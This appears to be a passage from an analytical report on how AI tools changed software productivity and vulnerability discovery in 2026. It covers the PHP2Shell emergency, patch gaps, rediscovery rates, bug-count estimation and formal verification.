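| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

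The main figures are a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. The researchers got each figure by adding up estimates from different groups of developers, rather than by following one group as it adopted all three kinds of tool. The figures are also averages of each person's percentage change, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% rise. For the most active quarter of developers, the effects of the three kinds of tool on commits add up to about 90%, which is a better guide to what AI does for the people who maintain large projects.

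More releases did not lead to more use. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps appeared in the Apple App Store each month from 2023 to early 2025, and by April 2026 the number was about 100,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Yet the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months was flat or falling. The share of new Apple apps that got fewer than ten ratings in those three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

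The researchers could not tell whether the new apps were worse than earlier ones or just as good but unable to get noticed in a crowded store. Either way, the result concerns new products competing for users. A fix to Firefox goes to people who already have the browser, so flat downloads of new apps are not evidence against the value of fixing bugs.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed about 300 million records of work at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. AI agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revising.

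These two studies reach the same conclusion, one using data from public projects and the other from private firms. Together they are strong evidence that AI increases developers' output of finished software by less than it increases their output of code.

### Why a large gain becomes a small one

Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to produce a piece of software, and planning, reviewing, testing and releasing it take the other 70%. If AI makes writing code three times as fast, a job that took 100 hours now takes 10 hours of writing and 70 of everything else. The total falls by 20%, to 80 hours.

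In general, if a task takes a share *p* of a job's total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job takes 1 − *p* + *p*/*s* of its original time. This is Amdahl's law. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the job would still take 70 of its original 100 hours, so output per hour could rise by at most 43%.

The saving can be smaller still if AI adds to the remaining work. Suppose that 20 of the 70 hours are review, and that reviews take 50% longer because the code is longer or unfamiliar. The total is then 90 hours, and half of the original saving is lost. Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews take longer and require more revisions suggests that something like this happens in practice.

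Demirer and colleagues fitted a more flexible version of this idea to their autocomplete figures. In their model, each stage combines what comes from the stage before with human effort. If the stage before produces *A* times as much and people put in the same effort, this stage produces *G* times as much, where

*G* = (0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The formula fits the data best with the values 0.75 and −3. The first is roughly how much a stage depends on material from the stage before, and the second reflects how badly extra material substitutes for human effort. With autocomplete, developers produced 3.28 times as many lines of code. For that increase, the formula gives 1.54 times as many changed files, which in turn gives 1.30 times as many commits. The measured figures were 1.51 and 1.36. Even with an unlimited supply of code, the formula allows the next stage to produce only 1.59 times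 as much.

The close match is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the two numbers to fit the figures. Interactive agents are a better test, and for them the formula predicted gains in files, commits and pull requests that were far too small. This is probably because these agents also help with later stages, such as preparing the pull request. The bottleneck moves as AI takes on more of the process, so the limits measured in 2025 are not permanent.

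Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents had more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher achieved overall. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful because in the GitHub data agents increased lines of code several times more than they increased pull requests. If much of Anthropic's new code was verbose or unimportant, the true gain would be smaller. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

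Other evidence suggests that some individuals now produce a great deal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined changes merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's merged work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made these time estimates, so they are rough. A large gain on one project is also compatible with much smaller gains across all developers.

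### What follows for fixing bugs

AI also speeds up some stages of fixing a bug more than others. The overall speedup depends on whose time the calculation covers, because the person who finds a bug in open-source software is often not the person who fixes it.

Suppose a maintainer spends seven hours on each reported bug: one on triage, two on writing a patch, three on reviewing and testing it, and one on releasing it. If AI drafts the patch and the maintainer needs only half an hour to finish it, the total falls to five and a half hours, or 21% less. But if AI also triples the number of real bugs people report, the maintainer spends 16.5 hours fixing three bugs instead of 7 hours fixing one. Each fix takes less time and the software has fewer known bugs, but the maintainer works more than twice as much, which is roughly what happened at curl.

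The most useful next step is therefore to reduce the hours spent on triage, review and testing. Google's automated triage for Chrome does this, as do bug reports with a reliable test case. A faster bug finder adds reports to the queue without saving maintainers any time.

The company that ordered its developers to double their output dealt with the queue differently, by sending many changes through without a human reviewer. This is riskier for security fixes, because many AI-written patches pass the automatic checks but are still wrong. An AI reviewer might catch some of these, as Sashiko does for the Linux kernel, but a reviewer based on a similar model could miss the same errors as the model that wrote the patch.

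Releases limit the delivery of bug fixes less than the GitHub figures suggest. A new feature may need its own release, but one release can contain any number of fixes. Firefox 150, for example, contained 271. A project could therefore deliver ten times as many fixes without publishing more releases. Delivery depends on how much testing each release needs and how soon users install it.

None of these studies measured vulnerability repair separately, so they can't show how much AI has reduced the work involved. The most direct test would be to attach AI-drafted patches to a random subset of incoming bug reports and record how many hours maintainers spent on each report before merging a fix. The researchers would also need to check later how many of the fixes were incomplete. Maintainers would not choose the reports, so they could not hold back the ones that suit AI, as the developers in METR's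 second trial did.

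## The PHP emergency and the race between fixes and attacks

A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can help attackers find the flaw it fixes. In October 2026 this became an emergency for much of the web. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. Researchers auditing PHP with OpenAI models had found two critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in.

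The news leaked early, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others limited access to their sites. Six weeks later the security press was still arguing about the emergency. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted.

### A known problem that nobody had fixed

In 2024, PHP had its first outside security audit in years, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). While fixing one of the audit's findings, a developer, not an AI, first noticed that PHP could misbehave when it ran out of memory. The security team suspected that an attacker might exploit this, but nobody could work out how.

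Every possible repair would have broken existing websites, made it easier to knock a server offline, or required changes to many third-party add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

AI ended the delay by showing that the attack was possible. On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began auditing PHP as part of Patch the Planet, the programme OpenAI started with Trail of Bits. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack on the flaw from 2024. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the fix became the Foundation's top priority. The security company Wiz sent its own report on 24 August. PHP's developers had scanned the code with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but the Foundation says the August reports made the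 full danger clear.

*PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) quotes the BBC's Joe Tidy as saying that the people who worried in 2024 had been right but lacked the skill to prove it without AI. That may slightly overstate the models' role. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif credited another researcher with discovering the vulnerability and developing an attack. Even so, AI's main contribution was to turn an old suspicion into proof, which persuaded the team to act but is also what an attacker wants.

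Like curl, PHP received many useless reports along with the useful ones. Between 1 July and mid-October, its security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If each CVE came from one report, about one report in eight led to a CVE.

### How the secret came out

The Foundation sent the patch in advance to large hosting companies and to distributors, which package PHP for their own users, so that they could update as soon as the flaws became public. The flaws stayed secret for about ten weeks.

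| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw |
| 17 October | Amazon records the first attempted attack |
| 20 October | The two CVE numbers and a video of Calif's attack circulate online |
| 21 October, early | The distributor Chainguard releases the patch to its users |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes, a day ahead of plan |
| 23–24 October | An attacker breaks into firewalls in several countries |
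| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws |

Calif had published the video by mistake and deleted it, but copies spread and sped up other people's attempts to build an attack. The PHP developers could not release the fix at once because they were still packaging it. On the evening of 20 October the Foundation looked at several supposed attacks that people were sharing and found none that worked.

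The Foundation objected most strongly to Chainguard's early release, which let attackers study the fix while everyone else was waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) replies that those reports don't hold up. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates Amazon's record of an attempt to 17 October, so there had been at least one real attempt by then. But Barnes has the better argument, because one attempt by an attacker who already knows about a flaw is much less dangerous than giving every attacker the means to find it.

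The case is also a partial test of the Linux kernel's new rule, which treats any bug found with AI as public from the start because several people tend to find it at once. Three organisations did report the same PHP flaw within two weeks, but there was no wave of attacks in the ten weeks before the fix, and the large hosting companies used that time to prepare. Following the rule would probably have done serious damage here, because the team had no fix ready in August and a public report would have left every PHP site exposed until there was one.

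### Who was slow to update

On the day of the release, operators were trying to find out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new package and how to check that it had been installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). PHP is often embedded in other products, such as firewalls, whose owners may have to wait for the manufacturer to supply an update.

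Others were running versions too old to receive the fix, because PHP's developers patched only version 8.2 and later. Greig reports that VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them used versions that no longer get updates, and only 85,000 had the newest release available just before the emergency. The owner of an outdated server has to move to a newer version first, which can break a website written for the old one. The security team at the network equipment company Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch.

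To protect themselves, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, and Japanese banks did the same with their services. For most affected organisations, lost access to a website was the main visible harm from PHP2Shell.

### The harm that followed

Early reports were reassuring. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.) By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but mass attacks had still not appeared, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

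On 29 October, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, described a campaign that broke into 24 firewalls, two of them in an environment linked to the US government. On the other 22, the attacker did little more than install a backdoor.

Dream found logs that recorded the break-ins, which is fairly strong evidence that they happened. It blamed a Chinese attacker because of the language, tools and AI models involved, but the evidence for this is weaker, since anyone can use Chinese tools. The attacker had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and had also installed Claude Code. In a separate case, attackers took password data from a European government body and showed signs of using AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts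 Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

Millions of addresses run PHP, but the known victims number only in the dozens, probably mainly because the attack was difficult and had to be adapted to each kind of target. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, thinks that keeping the flaws secret worked but that luck helped too. The number of known victims will probably rise, since many victims discover a break-in only months later, and an attacker who has left a way back in may not have used it yet.

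The first fixes were also incomplete. On 19 November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, and one of those patches completed a partial fix from the October release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, news broke of phpAfterShell, a flaw that reopened the same line of attack. According to the Foundation, a person works on every PHP patch, though AI may still help write them. In the final weeks, the developers had worked through weekends and around the clock.

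### A success or a cost of AI auditing

Both flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, so AI did not create the danger. PHP's developers had known about part of the problem for about two years without fixing it, and they released a fix ten weeks after AI-assisted researchers proved that an attack was possible. This success is better evidence of benefit than a large count of bugs, because the flaws were severe and nobody doubts that they were real.

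The same proof also led to a leaked video, a rushed release, sites going offline and some break-ins that probably would not have happened in October otherwise, though they might have happened later, with nobody prepared. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, considers the process a model of cooperation between researchers and AI companies until it "broke down" at the critical moment.

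The size of the benefit depends on whether attackers would soon have found the flaws themselves. Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, which suggests that current models can find it fairly easily. But both were taking part in the same programme, which makes the shared timing less surprising. The attempted attack on 17 October is more informative. Whittaker offers two explanations for early attacks like it, which are that the attackers stole details of the flaws or that they found them independently. Theft would mean that the audit helped the attackers, while independent discovery would mean that it came only just in time.

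The evidence up to early December suggests that the audit did much more good than harm, mainly because the attack was hard to adapt to different PHP servers. If it had worked unchanged on all of them, the outcome could have been much worse, because servers were updated slowly.

### Why a fix helps an attacker

Someone looking for an unknown vulnerability has to search a whole program, which may contain millions of lines of code. A published fix narrows the search to the lines that changed and confirms that they contained a mistake. The attacker still has to turn the mistake into a working attack, but only once, whereas every user has to install the update.

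The patch gap has two parts. The first runs from when a fix becomes visible in public code until the project releases a version with it. Firefox's developers work in public, so their fixes are often visible before users can get them. In June 2026 Anthropic used 18 Firefox patches to study how AI could build attacks from published fixes. Their median wait for release was 19 days.

The second part runs from the release until users install it. PHP's developers kept their fix private until release day, so for most users the first part lasted only the few hours after Chainguard's early release, and almost all of the danger was in the second part.

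Attacks can begin soon after a fix is released. In July, attacks on WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, began about 90 minutes after an emergency patch, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Few website owners had probably read the announcement by then.

A simple invented model shows how the speed of attackers and the speed of users interact. Suppose a share *n* of users never update, and half of the remaining unpatched users update in every period of *h* days. After *t* days, the share still exposed is

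*n* + (1 − *n*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

| Attack ready after | Half of the rest update every | Never update | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 50% | 63% |
| 1 day | 7 days | 50% | 95% |
| 1 day | 2 days | 50% | 85% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 5% | 29% |

The first row resembles a slow attacker and an old server product. When AI cuts the attacker's time from two weeks to a day, the exposed share rises from 63% to 95%. Faster updates make only a modest difference because half of the users never install the patch. The last row is closer to a browser that updates itself, where defenders can win even against a fast attacker.

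### Faster releases

Mozilla and Google have shortened the first part of the gap by releasing a new browser version every two weeks. Anthropic made its measurement when Firefox still had a cycle of about four weeks. If fixes arrive evenly through the cycle, they wait half of it on average, so halving the cycle should save about a week. Canonical has also shortened its update cycle for Ubuntu's kernels.

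This does much less for a PHP server that nobody looks after, because a project can release a fix the same day but can't make the owner install it. The PHP Foundation has also hired more security staff and begun to let a majority decide when the team disagrees, which should prevent another two-year delay before a fix is released.

### Restricting the strongest models

AI companies have limited who can use their best bug-finding models to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally capable tools. Calif and PHP's developers had access to restricted OpenAI models through Patch the Planet, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners.

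Open-weight models limit how long this advantage can last. Anyone can download one, and its developer can't withdraw it or see what people do with it. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the strongest restricted models. In October, Mozilla reported signs that one of them, GLM-5.3, could do work similar to what Anthropic had measured in June, which was building attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published. Restricting access to newer models doesn't stop people from using open-weight models this way.

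A few months can still be valuable. That is several times longer than Firefox's 19-day gap, and it would have been long enough for PHP's developers to write and distribute their patch, which took ten weeks. But it is much too short for the half of vulnerable PHP systems that may never be updated, or for most of the bugs that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects, which still had no known fix in November. Restriction therefore protects well-maintained software much more than neglected software.

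Restricting access also disadvantages defenders who are left out, such as curl's Daniel Stenberg. They lose some of the head start, although attackers who rely on public models don't benefit from the restricted period either.

### When the fixes themselves cause trouble

In November Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned that a mass of fixes could cause outages. Any update can break something, and a company that runs hundreds of programs may have to install many updates at once. Careful companies test updates before installing them, which prevents some outages but lengthens the patch gap, and attackers now need less time to exploit it.

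PHP's developers were the first to face this choice. They held back a repair partly because it might have broken working websites and add-ons. Their concern was reasonable in 2024, when nobody knew of a practical attack, but the balance changed once a model could help someone build one. Delaying the fix for a critical flaw is now usually riskier than releasing it quickly if anyone on the internet can reach the system, but a few weeks of testing is often still safer for the many low-severity bugs that AI tools find.

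## Whether finding more bugs leaves fewer for attackers

A fix protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have found the bug and used it. With PHP2Shell that seems likely, because somebody attempted the attack four days before PHP released its fix. For most of the bugs that projects fixed in 2026, nobody knows. If a program contains a limited number of vulnerabilities, and attackers tend to find the same ones as defenders, each fix leaves attackers with fewer to use. If the number is practically unlimited, attackers can use a different one. Security researchers were arguing about this long before AI models could find bugs.

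### The case against looking for vulnerabilities

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) compared the harm of publishing a vulnerability with the harm of keeping quiet about it. Publishing it, even with a fix, exposes people who haven't updated. Keeping quiet does no harm unless an attacker finds the same vulnerability independently. If one does, a small group attacks in secret until somebody notices, and then public attacks follow.

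Let *P* be the harm from the public attacks, *S* the harm from the secret ones and *r* the chance that an attacker rediscovers the vulnerability. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

*r* × (*S* + *P*) > *P*

Suppose the public attacks would do 100 units of harm and the secret ones 50. If *r* is 10%, keeping quiet leads to 15 units of harm on average and publishing leads to 100. If *r* is 80%, keeping quiet leads to 120, so publishing is better.

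Rescorla had no direct figure for *r* and estimated it from the rate of new reports. If a program has few vulnerabilities, reports should become rarer as the program ages and fewer remain to be found. If reports keep arriving at the same rate, the program must have very many vulnerabilities, and two people will seldom find the same one. Rescorla examined reports on Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 in a US government database and found no clear decline for any of them. On the interpretation most favourable to bug hunting, people took about two and a half years to find half of the vulnerabilities. Rescorla concluded that the data did not show enough improvement in security to justify the effort.

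The argument is weaker for some software today. *P* is much smaller for a browser that updates itself than it was in 2004, when many computers went unpatched for months, but it is still large for a PHP server that nobody maintains. Rescorla also acknowledged that automatic discovery might be worthwhile.

### What happened in OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter objected in *Milk or Wine* (2006) that Rescorla's database did not reliably record when a vulnerability had entered the code. They traced 140 vulnerabilities through the code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first, and found that 87 were already present when the study period began in 1998.

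Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the seven and a half years to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to the reports and estimated that people had found about 68% of the vulnerabilities in the original code, which would leave roughly 40. However, they could not measure how hard people were searching, and reports also fall when people search less. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people contributing vulnerability fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

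The two sides' results were closer than their conclusions suggest. In OpenBSD, people took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original vulnerabilities, almost the same as Rescorla's most favourable figure. Both results are compatible with the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities falling slowly.

Later work supported the more hopeful view. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, up to 2020. They concluded that both became less vulnerable with age, although newer code was not necessarily more secure.

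Then AI models found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox in a few months. The falling rate of reports had shown only that people were running out of bugs they could find with their existing methods. People had also missed bugs in OpenSSL, the encryption library. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, a forum post, describes three vulnerabilities that had been in its code for 25 to 27 years despite heavy scrutiny.

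### How often two searchers find the same vulnerability

The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) measured rediscovery among 207 vulnerabilities for which a private group had attacks between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, other people found and published 5.7% of the vulnerabilities the group was keeping secret. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. On average, a vulnerability stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years.

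*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, nearly all of high or critical severity. Of these, 12.7% had been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

Both figures probably underestimate how often attackers find the same bugs as defenders. RAND could see only rediscoveries that became public, so it missed cases where a second group also held a vulnerability in secret. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until a fix came out, since few people report a bug that is already public. Records also omit some duplicates. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

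Rearranging Rescorla's formula shows how much harm secret attacks must do, relative to public ones, for publishing a vulnerability to be the better choice.

| Estimate of rediscovery | Chance | Secret attacks must do more than |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, one year | 5.7% | 16.5 times the harm of public attacks |
| Herr and colleagues | 12.7% | 6.9 times |
| RAND, 14 years | 40% | 1.5 times |
| Two in three | 67% | 0.5 times |

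The last row may be closer to the situation in 2026 for bugs that AI finds easily. Linux's security team now sees duplicate reports every day. A passage quoted on the forum Hacker News says that OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified code matching four of six vulnerabilities later fixed in dnsmasq, a small network program. Six bugs in one program, chosen by the company that sells the tool, are far too few to give a general rate. But if the chance of rediscovery has risen from one in eight to close to one in two, the case for finding and fixing these bugs is much stronger than it was in 2004.

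### Estimating how many bugs are left

The overlap between two searches can also be used to estimate how many bugs a program contains. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, borrowed the method from biologists who count frogs in a pond. If two independent searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ bugs, and *m* of them are the same, the total is about

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one search finds 20 bugs and another finds 30, with 6 in common. The second search found 6 of the first one's 20 bugs, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the bugs, there are 100 in total. Together the searches found 44 different bugs, so about 56 remain. With numbers this small, Geer recommends adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result, which gives a total of 92.

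The method assumes that every bug is equally likely to be found and that finding a bug in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. Similar AI models break both assumptions because they find the same bugs easy and the same bugs hard. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, 20 of them easy. Two similar models each find 18 of the easy bugs and 4 of the 80 hard ones, with 16 bugs found by both. The formula estimates a total of 22 × 22 / 16, or about 30 bugs. Together the models have found 28 different bugs, so only about 2 appear to remain when there are actually 72.

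In *Needles and haystacks*, a test by the security company Semgrep, three leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all recognised a serious FreeBSD bug when given only the function that contained it. When given the whole file, Claude Opus 4.6 eventually picked out the right function in seven of eight attempts and GPT-5.4 in two. Using several models helps because they differ in how reliably they locate a bug, but they can also have much in common, so their agreement is weak evidence that no other bugs remain.

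The formula can also overestimate the total number of bugs. If one team searches Firefox's JavaScript engine and another its image decoders, they will find almost none of the same bugs, and the estimate will be far too large.

Geer described a second method, which uses two searches of equal effort and removes the bugs found in the first before the second begins. If the searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ bugs, the estimated total is *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂). In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, from the bug bounty company HackerOne, Aggarwal and Singh used this method to argue that software has far more vulnerabilities than people thought. In their example, an AI system finds 800 vulnerabilities and then 720, which implies a total of 8,000. But they made up both numbers, so the example illustrates their conclusion and isn't evidence for it.

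Figures from Firefox show why the method is hard to apply. Anthropic's search found 22 vulnerabilities and Mozilla's later one found 271, so the method gives an estimated total of about minus two. The second search used a stronger model and more effort, so it found bugs that the first had little chance of finding. Similarly, any estimate based on today's models covers only the bugs those models can find.

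### Bobby Holley's claim that defenders can finish the job

Firefox's Bobby Holley takes the most optimistic position, writing in an April post for Mozilla that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. Holley argues that attackers have had an advantage because they need only one bug and could spend months of expert work looking for one that defenders' automated tools would miss. If machines can find every bug that people can, finding bugs becomes easy for defenders too, and most of that advantage disappears.

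In support, Holley said that the Firefox team had seen no type of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, and that an elite researcher could have found every bug the team had seen from the model. Holley therefore doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds of vulnerability, since people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about whether it works correctly.

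The second observation is weak evidence about future models because it describes only one model from early 2026. The word "finite" doesn't settle much either, because every program has a finite number of bugs at any moment but developers keep adding more.

In a simple model where developers add *a* vulnerabilities a month and defenders find and fix a share *f* of those present each month, the number of vulnerabilities eventually settles at *a*/*f*. The figures below are invented.

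| Situation | Added per month | Share fixed per month | Number settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 5% | 400 |
| AI finds bugs | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| AI finds bugs and writes more code | 60 | 50% | 120 |
| Code becomes too complex to check well | 60 | 10% | 600 |

The last row is Mozilla's own caveat, from a footnote to the post. Mozilla warns that AI-assisted development could make programs too complex for people to understand, and that bugs could then become harder to find at least as fast as the tools improve. It calls human understanding essential for critical software such as browsers and operating systems. Holley's prediction thus depends on developers keeping their code understandable even when AI could produce more of it faster.

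### Fix counts, severity and new code

If defenders were close to finding all the bugs, the number of fixes should eventually fall. Firefox fixed fewer vulnerabilities in its two main October releases than in April, but the second had more than twice as many fixes as the first. In November, Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote that many recent releases had included more security fixes. Chrome's number of fixes was still high in December. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026).

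These counts don't show that the supply of bugs is endless, because the amount of searching also rose, and more searching can find more bugs even as fewer remain. A fairer test would repeat Ozment and Schechter's method, counting only bugs that were in the code before 2026, and would run the same model with the same budget every few months. Mozilla and Google have the code histories to do this, but neither appears to have published such a count.

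Severity hasn't fallen much either. Mozilla gave a high severity rating to 66% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150, and to 65% of all vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159 six months later. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports a Google analysis in which half of AI-discovered vulnerabilities allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own programs on someone else's computer.

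Much less is known about how many vulnerabilities AI-written code adds. In OpenBSD, people reported an average of 6.6 vulnerabilities per million lines of added or changed code. If AI-written code is about as safe per line, a project that triples its new code will add about three times as many vulnerabilities. But Ozment and Schechter, who compared only eight releases, found no clear link between a release's size and its number of vulnerabilities. Checking new code before release, as Google does for Chrome, can offset some of the increase.

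### What attackers did in 2026

The most important outcome is how often attackers succeed. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identified 495 vulnerabilities first known to have been exploited in the first half of the year. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while published CVEs grew by 45%, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) measured a similar rise of 13%, and the security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 40 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the second quarter, about the same as before.

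Counts of exploited vulnerabilities vary widely by source. For the same six months, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 239 and the US government's catalogue lists 82. The trends are more reliable than the totals, and none of these sources shows attacks growing nearly as fast as discoveries.

VulnCheck also found 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, with evidence of attacks on 14 of them. That is 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. So the surge in AI-found bugs did not give attackers many new opportunities. The low rate also suggests that attackers never use the great majority of vulnerabilities, so most fixes prevent no attack.

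VulnCheck's timing data show how much earlier discovery could help:

| First known attack | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By the day the CVE was published, or with no CVE published | 116 | 23% |
| Within the next month | 75 | 15% |
| Later | 304 | 61% |

Finding a bug before attackers do is most useful for the first group. The 304 vulnerabilities in the last row had been public for more than a month before the first known attack, 55 of them for over four years. Most of the victims probably needed to install an existing fix, so better bug finding would not have helped them.

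If AI were using up the supply of bugs that attackers rely on, the first group should shrink. Its share fell from 29% in 2025 to 23% in the first half of 2026. If the 2025 share also applied to the second half of that year, the number fell from about 130 in that half to 116 in the next. This small drop is in the direction Holley predicted, but Mozilla began searching with Mythos Preview only partway through the period. The 2026 figure will also probably rise, because evidence of an attack can take months to appear.

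Attackers are exploiting published vulnerabilities sooner. VulnCheck's median time from a CVE's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure, according to Rapid7 figures reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Rapid7 found signs of AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked, according to *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026), although investigators can't always tell when an attacker has used it. At the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

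The data through the autumn therefore show neither the disaster some people feared nor a clear fall in attacks. The totals are of vulnerabilities rather than victims, so a flaw used against a million computers counts the same as one used against a single company. This means the harm could change a great deal while the totals stay flat.

### Proving that a type of bug is absent

A search that finds no bugs doesn't show that the code is safe, because there can be too many inputs to test. For a function that takes two 64-bit numbers, testing every value of one while the other stays fixed would take almost 600 years at a billion tests per second. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof, which a computer checks step by step, to show that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers.

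Such proofs used to take too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. On 22 October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found. Anthropic described the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

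The proofs cover only specific conditions. One proof, for a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip, shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they do only one thing at a time. It does not cover larger inputs, programs that use the library in other ways, or errors that appear only when several parts of a program run at once. It also would not rule out a mistake like Chrome's 13-year-old sandbox escape, which was not a memory error.

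Formal verification can also miss bugs because, as a reader commented on LWN (2026), it checks that code matches its specification, and specifications can have bugs too. If a specification mistakenly says that any user may read a file, a program that lets everyone read it can still be proved correct.

Within those limits, a proof shows that no memory errors remain for a stronger model to find, which even a very thorough search can't do. The guarantee lasts until somebody changes the code, and then the proof has to be checked again and perhaps rewritten. If AI can keep doing that cheaply, proofs offer a better route to Holley's goal than finding bugs one at a time, at least for memory errors in small libraries. Nobody has yet proved a whole browser free of memory errors, and attackers can still look for bugs in the parts that no proof covers.

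## Whether these benefits show that continued AI development is worth its risks

Some supporters of continued AI development cite cybersecurity as a benefit. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman wrote that AI was already strengthening defences against cyberattacks and that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Kimball and the Washington Free Beacon had made similar arguments against proposals to halt data centres or AI development.

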